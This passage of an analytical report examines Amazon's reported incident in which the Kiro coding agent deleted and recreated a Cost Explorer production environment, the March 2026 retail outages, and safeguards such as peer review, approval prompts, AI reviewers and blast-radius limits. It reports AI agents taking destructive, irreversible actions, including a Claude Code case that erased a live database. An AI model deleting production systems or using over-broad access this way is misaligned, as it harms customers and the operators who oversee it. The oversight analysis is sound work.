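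Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. One group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule allowed the action, forbade it or had the assistant ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, a higher share than the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups didn't see exactly the same prompts.

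AI developers are increasingly handing routine approvals to a model. Kiro now offers a mode called "Approve for me", in which a model approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. The mode applies only to actions that the user's own rules don't cover. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. With either company's product, an engineer still needs to review a request to delete a production environment carefully.

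### What training could and could not fix

The FT reported that Amazon introduced staff training, but Amazon hasn't published the training's content or said who it is for, whether it is compulsory or how many people have completed it. The training is hard to assess because it could be a full course on supervising agents or a short reminder about access rules.

The spokesperson's account suggests it would be useful to train engineers to check which role they are using before they start an agent, and whether that role can change production. This is harder than it sounds because an AWS role's actual permissions depend on several policies at once. The training works better if engineers also have a tool that shows them those permissions.

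Engineers could also learn to give narrower instructions and to question proposed changes. An engineer might tell Kiro to diagnose a fault without changing anything, then ask what its repair would delete and whether a less drastic one is possible. The columnist gave similar advice. Engineers also need to know which settings suppress approval prompts, because those settings let the agent act without giving them a chance to refuse.

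Teaching people about the danger may do little by itself. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey offers no evidence that awareness makes people more careful, though it can't show that awareness makes them careless. TechTarget cites a similar gap in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In that survey, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

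Practising a specific habit may work better than hearing warnings. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. This too is only a correlation, and careful developers may do both. But it suggests training should have engineers work through realistic proposals, including some they ought to refuse.

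Training can't fix a role with too many permissions or an unclear prompt. It also can't keep an engineer alert through the fiftieth request of a session. In Anthropic's experiment the dangerous command was obvious, so the testers who approved it more likely did so because they weren't paying attention than because they lacked knowledge.

### The Correction of Error process

Amazon says it uses its Correction of Error (COE) process to learn from incidents like the one in December. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* says the process aims to prevent the same failure from recurring and to draw lessons that help with other kinds of incident.

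According to AWS's *Correction of Error (COE)*, the team writes a document that answers a fixed set of questions, including what happened, how it affected customers and the business, what the root cause was and what data supports the findings. The team also considers what the incident means for security and other aspects of the system's design. In its public statement, Amazon said it reviews incidents "irrespective of customer impact", so it would still review an interruption that prompted no customer inquiries.

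AWS's advice to customers sets a useful standard for such a review. *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* (2023) tells teams to identify the contributing factors, decide on preventive actions and work out why existing tests missed the problem. It also warns against ending the search after finding the first contributing factors, and against blaming human error without providing "any training or automation that could prevent human errors".

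By this standard, a review that finds an engineer misunderstood their privileges should also establish how the role came to have those permissions, why no one noticed, and why the engineer couldn't easily see what the role allowed. Training can help with the misunderstanding, but the excess permissions need a technical fix. Amazon may have dealt with all of this internally, but it hasn't said whether the training resulted from its review.

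## Mandatory peer review for production access

Amazon responded to the December incident with "mandatory peer review for production access". Engineers who have misunderstood a role or stopped reading prompts are unlikely to notice their own mistake, but a colleague might. However, Amazon's phrase could describe several checks, and some would have come too early, or in the wrong place, to catch the reported deletion.

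### Three kinds of peer review

Code review is the most familiar kind of peer review. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, which shows the affected lines, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the team's shared code. AWS's *Perform peer review for code changes* advises customers to have at least one other person approve every change before merging. A pipeline, or chain of automated steps, then installs the approved code in production.

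Colleagues can also review a planned change to a live system, even if it involves no new code. The engineer writes down the planned change, the systems it affects and how to undo it. AWS's *Change Management categories and priorities* calls for formal review and approval of changes with an uncertain outcome, such as altering a firewall rule for a new service. AWS cites research suggesting that review within the team can control the risk as well as the approval committees some companies use.

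In the third kind, a colleague approves a person's access to live systems for a limited time. AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* defines this as a way to request, approve and track the use of a permission for a specific task. In a sample system AWS published for customers, the engineer fills in a form with the role and account they want, the reason, and how long they need. If a reviewer approves, the engineer can start multiple sessions until the time runs out. Colleagues can check the commands the engineer ran only afterwards, in AWS's logs.

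Amazon's wording suggests this third kind, because the company says it requires review for "access" and doesn't mention code or changes. But "access" could also be a press officer's shorthand for a broader rule.

### What Amazon's rule leaves open

The Stack pointed out on the day that Amazon didn't define "peer". A teammate knows the system but may share the engineer's assumptions about it or be reluctant to delay a friend's work. A manager can refuse more easily but may know less about what access a role grants.

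Agents make it harder to decide who counts as a peer reviewer. If Amazon treats Kiro as the author of a change, the engineer who gave it the task could count as the reviewer, and nobody else would check the change. If Amazon treats Kiro as an extension of the engineer, as the FT's sources described, another employee has to review the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research on agent-written pull requests in which the people involved often steered the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. A rule that counted such people as peers would add little to the approval prompt Kiro already shows its user.

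Amazon also didn't say whether an AI may act as the peer, or whether the rule applies only when an agent is involved. The wording suggests that it covers everyone, which would fit Amazon's argument that the same mistake could have happened with any tool. The rule is separate from the approval requirements reported for Amazon's retail systems in March 2026. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced those requirements.

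### The two-person norm before December

According to the FT's sources, AWS would normally have required a second person's approval before the engineers made their changes. Some outlets misreported this as a feature of Kiro. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* says Kiro typically requires two people to approve its proposed changes. The Decoder's summary of the same FT passage and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* instead apply the requirement to engineers making changes. The approval prompts in Kiro's documentation go only to its user, so customers don't get a built-in second approver.

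AWS had publicly described versions of this norm for about a decade. *Overview of Security Processes* (2016) said that changes going into production required peer review of their technical aspects. Employees who needed access to AWS's cloud systems had to request it and get approval from an owner or manager. Access ended automatically unless someone approved it again every 90 days.

Clare Liguori, a principal engineer at AWS, gave a much fuller account in June 2020, which AWS (2021) reprinted in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. A member of the team that ran a service had to approve every change before the merge, and the pipeline blocked unapproved changes. The rule covered infrastructure, configuration and operating-system patches as well as application code. Reviewers also judged whether the change was safe to install, and one sample checklist included whether the team could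 reverse it "without any issues". Liguori said in a 2021 InfoQ podcast, *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, that this review was the last time a person looked at a change before it reached customers.

By 2020, AWS required peer review for changes that went through a pipeline, and it had long required some form of approval for access. It isn't clear what AWS added after December, and the FT's account is consistent with two explanations. Access approvals may have lasted for weeks, so that an engineer could enter production at any time without telling anyone, and now needs a colleague's agreement each time. Or the old rule may have been meant to cover this work already, but AWS had exempted some engineers or tools and has now made review mandatory for them too.

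AWS states on a web page about operator access that the interfaces its staff use "enforce multi-person approval for sensitive operations". But the page is undated and is mostly about protecting customers' data from AWS employees, so it isn't evidence that anyone had to approve a repair to Cost Explorer in December.

In its submission to NIST, AWS urged government agencies to limit people's direct access to their systems as much as possible. Where staff did need special access, it advised controls at least as rigorous as those on the normal route. If the FT's sources are right, the engineer in the December incident had direct access to production with fewer checks than an ordinary code change would have faced. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without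 AI.

### Where each review would have come in December

Suppose the FT's account of the deletion is correct. The incident then had at least four steps, though nobody has published the details of any of them:

1. The engineer took on a role that could change production.
2. The engineer gave Kiro the task.
3. Kiro settled on deleting the environment and recreating it.
4. Kiro deleted the environment.

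Code review would have come between steps 3 and 4 only if the repair had gone through the team's shared code. If Kiro had submitted its repair as a pull request, a colleague could have rejected it, and the pipeline would have blocked it until someone approved it. A deletion command sent straight to AWS doesn't pass through the pipeline, so no code reviewer would have seen it.

Even with a pull request, a reviewer could have missed the danger. Changing one setting in a CloudFormation template can cause AWS to delete a resource and build a replacement, but the reviewer sees only the changed setting. The reviewer would have needed to know how the edit would affect the live system, or to see a list of everything it would delete.

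Approval of a planned change would also have come between steps 3 and 4, and it was the most likely of the three kinds to work. A colleague reading "delete the Cost Explorer production environment and rebuild it" could have asked how long customers would be without the service and whether a smaller repair would do. But the engineer would have had to pause Kiro once it had a plan and submit the plan for approval. Approval of "repair Cost Explorer" at step 2 would have come before deletion was under discussion.

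Access approval has the same weakness, because it comes before step 1. The colleague would have seen a role, an account, a reason and a length of time. "Fix a fault in Cost Explorer, two hours" is a reasonable request, and most reviewers would probably have granted it. Kiro would have chosen the deletion after the access was approved. Human engineers can also change their plans after getting access, but they often have a repair in mind when they ask. Someone about to hand the problem to an agent may not know what it will do.

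Access approval could still have helped if the colleague had noticed that the role was too broad for the job, which was the mistake Amazon blamed. But the engineer had reportedly misjudged the role's permissions, and a colleague seeing only the role's name on a form could easily have done the same. The form would have to list what the role can do, or at least flag that it can delete production systems.

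Splitting access into two requests would help more. A colleague could approve a read-only role while Kiro investigates, and the engineer would need a second approval for a role that can delete things. The second request would have to name the environment and explain why it needs to be deleted. AWS's *Best practice 5.2* similarly recommends that customers use a "two-person rule" for critical permissions such as the ability to delete data. Nothing Amazon has published shows that its own rule works this way. As worded, the rule makes a repeat of December less likely, but a colleague could follow it without ever hearing about the deletion.

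### What happens when agents make more changes

Reviewers miss things, and agents give them more to review. The effect is easy to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a department makes 500 changes to production a month and one of them is destructive. If reviewers catch 80% of destructive changes, the expected number that get through each month is

N × p × (1 − c) = 500 × 1/500 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2

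where N is the number of changes, p is the share that are destructive and c is the share of those that reviewers catch. The department goes from an accident every month to one every five months.

Now suppose agents let it make five times as many changes, with the same share of them destructive:

| Changes a month | Destructive changes | Share caught | Accidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
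| 500 | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 96% | 0.2 |

If reviewers are as good as before, the department is back to one accident a month. If the extra work makes them less careful and they catch only 60%, it has two a month, twice as many as it had with no review and no agents. They would have to catch 96% to get back to 0.2 a month.

The review workload also grows. At ten minutes each, 500 reviews a month take about 83 hours, and 2,500 take about 417 hours, which is roughly the working time of two and a half people.

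Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Even if the rate is the same, five times as many changes would produce five times as many mistakes. A fivefold increase is plausible, since *Balancing speed and safety*, AWS's guide to controlling coding agents, warns that one agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon.

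The arithmetic applies most directly to code review and planned changes. Requests for access may grow more slowly, because one approval can cover everything an agent does in a session. This reduces the reviewers' work, but each approval then covers more unreviewed actions.

### How carefully people review AI-written changes

In the survey by Sonar (2026), 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it. Thirty-eight percent said that reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

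Sonar has a commercial interest in code checking, and its 48% figure covers developers who check their own AI-assisted work, not peer review. Some of the other developers may rely on a colleague to check their work later, and that colleague may assume the developer has already done so.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers with no product to sell, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and other AI agents were the only reviewers of many of the rest. A person took part in a recorded review of 5,350 of the 33,596, or about 16%. The true share is probably higher, because people can read a change without leaving a comment.

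*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a more encouraging trend, as the share of agent-written pull requests that went unreviewed fell steadily over the study period. Developers seemed to skip reviews selectively. In projects that sometimes merged changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the figure ranged from 8% to 14%, depending on the type of change. Projects merged agents' changes faster than people's in every month of the study.

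A change can be reviewed without getting much attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Reviewers checked about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes.

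The same measure fell to 46% for changes with no detected AI use, so AI authorship can't explain the whole decline. Some of those changes may have involved AI that the researchers missed, or reviewers with more to read may be giving everything less time. Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people.

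If AWS's pipelines work as Liguori described, they would have blocked the thousands of unreviewed changes that open-source projects accepted. But a pipeline can check only that someone clicked "approve", not whether they read the change first. There is no comparable public research on how carefully colleagues read access requests.

### Hurried reviewers, smaller teams and emergencies

Mandatory peer review is the only new safeguard that Amazon named in its blog post, but AWS's own guidance acknowledges that human review can fail. *Balancing speed and safety* warns that sending every change to a person leads to "consent fatigue", in which reviewers approve by reflex. It treats human review as a secondary control to be added on top of automated checks.

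A second reviewer has an advantage over the engineer using the agent. The engineer may see dozens of prompts in a session and is keen to finish the task, whereas a colleague sees far fewer and comes to each request fresh. That advantage lasts only while requests are rare, so AWS's remedy is to match the depth of review to the risk, with light or even automated approval for routine changes and a second reviewer for the most sensitive ones. Any sensible scheme would require a second reviewer for deleting a production environment, but someone has to recognise the deletion before it happens.

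Quinn objected in March 2026 that Amazon may not have enough people for peer review, which depends on "the very humans Amazon has been laying off by the thousands", while the company was pressing those who remained to use AI tools. But approving access takes less time than reading code, so a smaller workforce could manage it if few engineers need to enter production by hand.

The objection is stronger where the reviewer has to know the system. In Liguori's account, the approver had to belong to the team that ran the service, so a team of six that loses two people has four left to do the work and review it. Reviewers from other teams can't easily fill the gap because they wouldn't know what depends on the environment. Amazon hasn't published how many access requests its engineers make or how long reviewers spend on them, so outsiders can't tell whether the layoffs have weakened the rule.

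Mandatory review can also delay emergency repairs. When a service fails at night, the engineer on call may have to wake a colleague before fixing it, while customers wait. Companies usually provide a faster way in, called "break-glass" access. AWS notes that access systems often include this option for urgent cases.

That exception could easily cover the situations in which agents do the most damage. According to the FT's sources, the engineers in both incidents had let an agent "resolve an issue". Engineers could call much repair work urgent because something is already broken. If urgency removes the second reviewer, the rule may not apply when an agent proposes a drastic fix.

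AWS's earlier practice offers a better model. In the process Liguori described, a team could speed up an urgent change by cutting the time the pipeline spent watching for problems, but it then had to review the change with some of the organisation's most experienced engineers. A similar rule for production access would let engineers read logs immediately and make them wait for a colleague's review only before deleting anything.

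Waiting for a peer reviewer would have done little harm with a billing tool like Cost Explorer. Even an hour spent finding one is short compared with the reported 13-hour interruption.

### Whether an AI can be the peer

An AI reviewer would ease the shortage of human reviewers and could work at any hour without getting tired. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that the volume of AI-generated code may overwhelm human testers and lead them to use AI for help. He expected more outages as a result, because the AI checking the code also makes mistakes.

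A second reviewer adds less the more often they miss the same changes as the first. In the invented department with 2,500 changes a month, five of them destructive, one reviewer who catches 80% of the destructive changes lets through one a month. A second reviewer who also catches 80%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would cut that to 0.2. If both reviewers miss the same changes, one destructive change a month still gets through.

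The same problem can arise when an AI reviews an agent's work. In *Balancing speed and safety*, AWS advises customers never to let the agent that wrote the code review it. AWS also recommends using a different model for the review where practical, because a separate session of the same model may have the same blind spots. Under this guidance, the AI reviewer screens the change and a person still decides whether to merge it.

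A human reviewer who starts from an AI's review may not provide an independent check. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, some of them starting from an AI-written review. Those developers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), apparently summarising the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews led developers to find more minor faults but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time. Newer models may write better reviews, but developers could still overlook problems the AI doesn't flag.

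An AI reviewing an access request, like a person, can't assess a command that the agent hasn't chosen yet. It could help more just before a deletion, by reading the command, looking up what depends on the environment and warning a human reviewer. But if it ran on the same model as the agent, it might also judge "delete and recreate" to be sensible.

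## Limiting how much one change can break

An agent, the engineer using it and a colleague reviewing its work can all make the same mistake. If they all think deleting and rebuilding an environment is a sensible repair, and the role permits it, the deletion goes ahead. Engineers prepare for this by limiting a change's blast radius, or how much of a system it can damage if it is wrong.

The harm from a bad change depends on how many customers it reaches and how long they wait for a fix. For an online shop, a rough estimate is

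lost orders = R × f × t

where R is the usual number of orders an hour, f is the share of customers the change affects, and t is the number of hours until the shop works again. Permissions, approval prompts and peer review reduce the number of bad changes. Controls on blast radius make f or t smaller for the bad changes that get through, so they still help when the other controls have failed.

AWS runs its Regions largely independently, so a mistake in one should leave the others working. This separation probably helped contain the December event, which Amazon called "extremely limited." It didn't protect customers in the affected Region, who would all have lost Cost Explorer at once if Kiro deleted its environment.

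### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a team installs a change for a small share of customers, watches for errors, and then extends it to more. Engineers call the first group a canary. If errors rise, an alarm stops the release automatically.

Suppose a shop normally takes 100,000 orders an hour, and a bad change makes every order fail for the customers it reaches. The table shows how many orders the shop loses.

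| Who gets the change | Fixed after an hour | Fixed after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 1% of customers | 1,000 | 250 |

The alarm responds to failed orders, so nobody has to recognise the change as dangerous beforehand. This matters for AI-written code, which can look better than it is. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Of these leaders, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, yet 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. As paddo points out, the survey doesn't match reviewed changes to later failures, so it can't show that good-looking code caused the incidents.

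A staged release can miss a fault that affects only unusual orders or takes days to appear. It also fails when a change, such as an edit to a shared database or central settings file, reaches everyone at once. According to paddo, the worst outages of the past year were triggered by configuration, data and automation, not pull requests. An agent repairing a live system may well make such a change, so teams need to stage those changes as carefully as new code.

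### Checks before deployment

A pipeline can also test a change before it reaches any users. AWS's *REL 8* (2020) advises customers to build these tests into their release process, including tests of individual pieces of code and how they work together, and automatic analysis of the code.

A program can list everything an infrastructure change would delete or replace and check the list against fixed rules. One rule might block any plan that deletes a production environment. Another might block a change to every Region at once, so that the team has to release it in stages. These checks would catch the harmless-looking CloudFormation edit that a human reviewer could miss. But like code review, they miss commands sent directly to AWS.

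### Deletion protection

Deletion protection is a setting on a resource that blocks requests to delete it, even from an engineer whose role permits deletion. In CloudFormation, for example, a team can turn on termination protection for a set of resources, and any request to delete the whole set then fails until someone turns the protection off.

If Cost Explorer's environment was a CloudFormation set, as Quinn claimed without giving a source, this lock would have blocked a direct attempt to delete it. Kiro might then have turned the lock off and tried again, if the engineer's role allowed that too. A company can prevent this by letting only a separate role remove locks. The lock also doesn't stop an update from replacing individual resources inside the set, so those need their own protection.

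*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident that the engineer Alexey Grigorev had with Claude Code. Grigorev was updating a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the automation misidentified which systems were real and erased the site's live network, services and database, including years of course data. AWS support helped him recover the data. He later wrote that letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

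In both cases, the explanation given includes a human setup mistake made before the agent acted. A lock on the database would have protected Grigorev's data even if no one had found the mistake.

### Tested rollback

Rollback means returning a system to its last working state. For new code, this can be as simple as reinstalling the old version. Deleted data has to be restored from a backup, and a team that has never practised doing this may discover during an outage that the backup is incomplete or takes hours to load.

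When a live environment needs rebuilding, it is safer to build the new one first, move customers to it, and delete the old one only after the new one has worked for a while. If the new environment fails, the team can move customers back in minutes. Kiro's reported plan to "delete and recreate" would have removed that option at the first step. Building the new environment first might have avoided the reported 13-hour interruption, or at least the part spent rebuilding. It can't help if the old environment is already too broken to use.

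### The March 2026 outages on Amazon's shop

Several outages hit Amazon's online shop in March 2026. They did not affect AWS, and nobody has reported a link to Kiro or the December incident. They still help show how much one change can break, because far more is public about their effects. Most of the detail comes from internal documents that Business Insider obtained.

On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. According to the documents, Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders and had about 1.6 million errors across its marketplaces worldwide, and its AI assistant Q was a primary contributor.

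On 5 March, Amazon's orders in North America fell by 99%. It lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many as on 2 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that the shop was down for nearly six hours and that customers couldn't complete purchases or see their account details and product prices. Amazon told the newspaper that the cause was an erroneous "software code deployment". According to the documents, one operator had made a change outside Modeled Change Management, Amazon's internal process for documenting and approving production changes.

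Amazon hasn't published how that process works. AWS offers customers a rough equivalent called Change Manager. AWS says each request follows a template that specifies details such as which alarm monitors the work and whether the change needs approval. A calendar helps teams avoid changes during important business events.

A process like this reduces risk only if engineers use it. On 5 March, one person apparently changed production without it, and the change affected nearly every order in North America. A deployment system that blocked any change without an approved record would have prevented that person from bypassing the process. Staged release would have limited how many orders the change affected, even if the operator had skipped the paperwork, provided that the system enforced the stages.

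### Amazon's rebuttal

On 11 March, Amazon disputed the FT's coverage of the outages in a blog post. It wrote that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon didn't identify this incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March, since the documents list Q as a contributor to it. The headline of *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the shop's crash to the wiki advice, which could lead readers to connect the advice with the much larger outage on 5 March. Nothing in Amazon's post supports that connection.

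Amazon maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI. It wrote that its systems had allowed "an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". In doing so, it admitted that the blast radius was too large. Quinn thought this was a poor defence because it means Amazon lacked the safeguards to stop one person's bad information from spreading through production.

An AI tool can also contribute to an outage without writing any code, by giving wrong advice that a person then follows. Amazon says something like this happened. A test for faulty AI-written code wouldn't have caught the problem, but a staged release might have.

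### The edited internal note

Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages on 10 March at a weekly operations meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's underlying technology, asked staff to attend the meeting, which is normally optional. Amazon called the meeting part of normal business.

The briefing note for the meeting, which the Financial Times saw, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with characteristics including a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

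Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this to the FT, which saw both versions, while Nolan attributes it to CNBC. Neither gives an explanation from Amazon. Whoever removed it may have been correcting a draft that overstated the role of AI, or may have wanted to keep an embarrassing phrase out of a widely read document.

The original note may be consistent with Amazon's public count of one AI-related incident, because Amazon counted outages from a single week, while the note, according to Roytburg, described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's post doesn't give a count for the earlier months. The FT pointed out that the note didn't specify which incidents the meeting would cover. The note is also evidence about how Amazon was deploying AI tools, whichever outages its writer had in mind.

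### Whether junior engineers needed senior approval

The FT, citing Treadwell's note, also reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed sign-off from engineers senior to them for any AI-assisted changes. In its blog post, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon also told the magazine it was inaccurate to suggest that these engineers now needed senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

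Amazon's post claims that the FT "corrected some of its initial assertions", but doesn't list them. One correction may have been to the wording about senior approval. *Amazon is putting more guardrails around AI coding after AWS outages*, a news item, quotes the FT as writing that the engineers "will now require" this approval, which announces a new rule. A full copy of the article has only "require", which could describe an existing rule. If the FT made this edit as a correction, it may have withdrawn the claim that the rule was new while still reporting that the rule existed. That would also fit Amazon's denial, which is about new requirements. This is a guess, because neither version comes with a correction notice.

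The full copy also doesn't claim that AI-written code caused the outages, which is the main claim Amazon disputed. It refers to "AI coding tools" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The FT may have removed a stronger claim, or Amazon may have been responding to other outlets' versions of the story. Amazon was right that some coverage wrongly brought in AWS, including the news item's headline.

Senior approval might have helped on 2 March, if the engineer was junior and a more experienced colleague knew that the wiki was out of date. It would not have stopped an experienced engineer who trusted the same advice. It also would not have applied on 5 March unless that change was AI-assisted, and nobody has reported that it was.

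### The 90-day reset

Business Insider's documents also described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Tier-1 systems, which directly affect shopping on Amazon, including ordering and payments. Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, according to Roytburg, who cites CNBC.

During the reset, engineers needed two reviewers for each change and had to document it in Amazon's internal tools. Automated checks tested changes against the company's central reliability rules, and directors and vice-presidents had to carry out audits. These requirements covered changes to the listed systems whether or not AI was involved, so Amazon could truthfully deny introducing approval rules specifically for AI users. Its blog post doesn't mention the reset.

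Most of these measures make a bad change less likely, but Amazon's own diagnosis was that an error had spread too far. Two reviewers can still approve a change that breaks the whole shop, particularly if they check it against the same outdated wiki. An audit may reveal that someone avoided the process, but only after orders have been lost. The automated checks come closest to limiting how much one change can break, since they can reject a change that affects too many systems at once. The reported measures don't include staged releases, deletion locks or rehearsed rollbacks. Amazon may already have had all of these for its shop, but if so, they didn't contain the failure on 5 March.

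Friction can also add risk. When each change takes longer to approve, engineers tend to combine several into one larger release, which has more ways to fail and makes the fault harder to find. But the security researcher Olejnik told Fortune that moving too quickly from human-centred coding to AI-run systems could mean missing safety checks. He said he was arguing against "speed for its own sake", not against deploying AI. The reset accepted the added risk of friction only for the systems where an outage stops people from shopping.

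### What happened when the 90 days ended

If the reset began with the meeting on 10 March, it ended around 8 June. Amazon hasn't announced whether it lifted the rules, extended them or made some permanent. It also hasn't published figures on outages during the reset, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules worked.

Amazon had a reason to be careful because it held Prime Day, its large annual sale, in June this year (James, 2026, *Amazon's Prime Day drives online sales in the US up 9.3%*). The 9.3% figure covers online retail across the country and is not evidence about Amazon's internal rules.

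Amazon's retail arm has continued to expand its use of AI. In April, while the reset was still scheduled to be in effect, Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026) listed principles for the retail arm's engineers. One, headed "No black boxes", requires every deployed solution to be "auditable, understandable, and traceable", even if that somewhat reduces performance. This should make it easier to find the cause of an outage, but it doesn't limit how far the outage spreads.

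In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that urges engineers across the company to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. The memo also warns that measures such as the number of code changes can do harm if teams treat them as targets. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, a repost of an AWS text, describes leading teams as running several agents in parallel and reviewing their output later. A team working this way can produce many more changes, which makes it more important to limit how much each one can break.

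### Deterministic and agentic safeguards

Amazon intended the reset to give itself time to develop longer-term protections, which the documents called "deterministic and agentic safeguards". It hasn't published a design for either kind.

A deterministic safeguard applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same change. For example, it might block any settings change that would reach more than 5% of customers within the first hour. Engineers can test the rule in advance, and neither a persuasive explanation nor a tired reviewer can alter the result. But the safeguard only catches problems that somebody wrote a rule for, so a rule that covers only code would let a dangerous settings change through.

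An agentic safeguard presumably uses an AI agent to review a change. The agent could look up which systems depend on the change and notice that the advice behind it came from an old wiki page. A fixed rule is unlikely to anticipate all of that. However, the agent can judge the same change differently each time, and like any AI reviewer, it may share the coding agent's blind spots.

Fixed rules and agent review work best together if the agent can add objections but can't overrule a rule. The agent might flag a deletion that no rule covers and send it to an engineer. A change that breaks the 5% rule stays blocked even if the agent classifies it as safe. However, frequent false alarms from the agent could bring back approval fatigue.

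People at Amazon have argued publicly for relying less on human attention. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that in June the company's top security engineer criticised having a person approve each AI decision, explaining that "Humans are not terribly consistent". In December, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presented an AWS technique that combines AI with mathematical logic to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software. Amazon hasn't connected this technique with the safeguards it planned in March.

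### How these controls compare with those from February

AWS announced its peer review rule in February, after the Kiro incident. The March controls belong to Amazon's retail business, and there is no public evidence that either business adopted the other's rules.

| Control | Where | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access | AWS | All production access, as worded | No end date given |
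| Staff training | AWS, as the FT reported | Not published | Not published |
| Two reviewers, documented changes, automated checks | Retail | Changes to about 335 systems, with or without AI | 90 days |
| Audits by directors and vice-presidents | Retail | Not published in detail | Part of the 90-day reset |
| Updated internal guidance after the wiki error | Retail | Not published in detail | No end date given |
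| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Retail, as the FT reported; Amazon denies introducing it | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Not reported |
| Deterministic and agentic safeguards | Retail | Not published | Planned as longer-term protection |

The disputed sign-off rule is the only control in the table that clearly depends on whether AI helped with a change. The agentic safeguards would use AI, but they could check a person's work as easily as an agent's.

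A limit on how many customers a change can reach works the same way whether a person or an AI tool came up with the change. Safeguards that apply only to AI-assisted changes can miss some of them. Amazon says that at least once, an engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. If the engineer typed the change by hand, a system looking for AI-written code would have found none, and a sign-off rule would have depended on the engineer mentioning the advice.

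## Was it user error or AI error?

Amazon says the December interruption was the user's fault and that AI had nothing to do with it. Its case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The engineer's role had broader permissions than intended.
2. The same failure could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.
3. Amazon has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.
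4. So it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved.

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), the FT's original report, attributes all four claims to Amazon, though the company never presented them as a single argument. The most ambitious is the conclusion that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, which would mean that Cost Explorer would have failed anyway.

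### The faulty role

Nobody with inside knowledge has disputed that the role was too broad, but an outside critic has. Flyingpenguin's blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* argues that if Amazon routinely gave agents the same permissions as their operators, that access was never "misconfigured". But Amazon may have had that policy and also set up this particular role wrongly.

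"Broader permissions than expected" could mean that someone gave the role permissions it shouldn't have had, or that the role was set up as designed and the engineer misjudged its permissions. Amazon's phrase "misconfigured role" suggests the first, but its spokesperson's later remark about the engineer's confusion fits either.

A badly configured role doesn't rule out the agent as a cause. A deletion in AWS requires both permission and a request, and Kiro reportedly made the request using the permission the role gave it.

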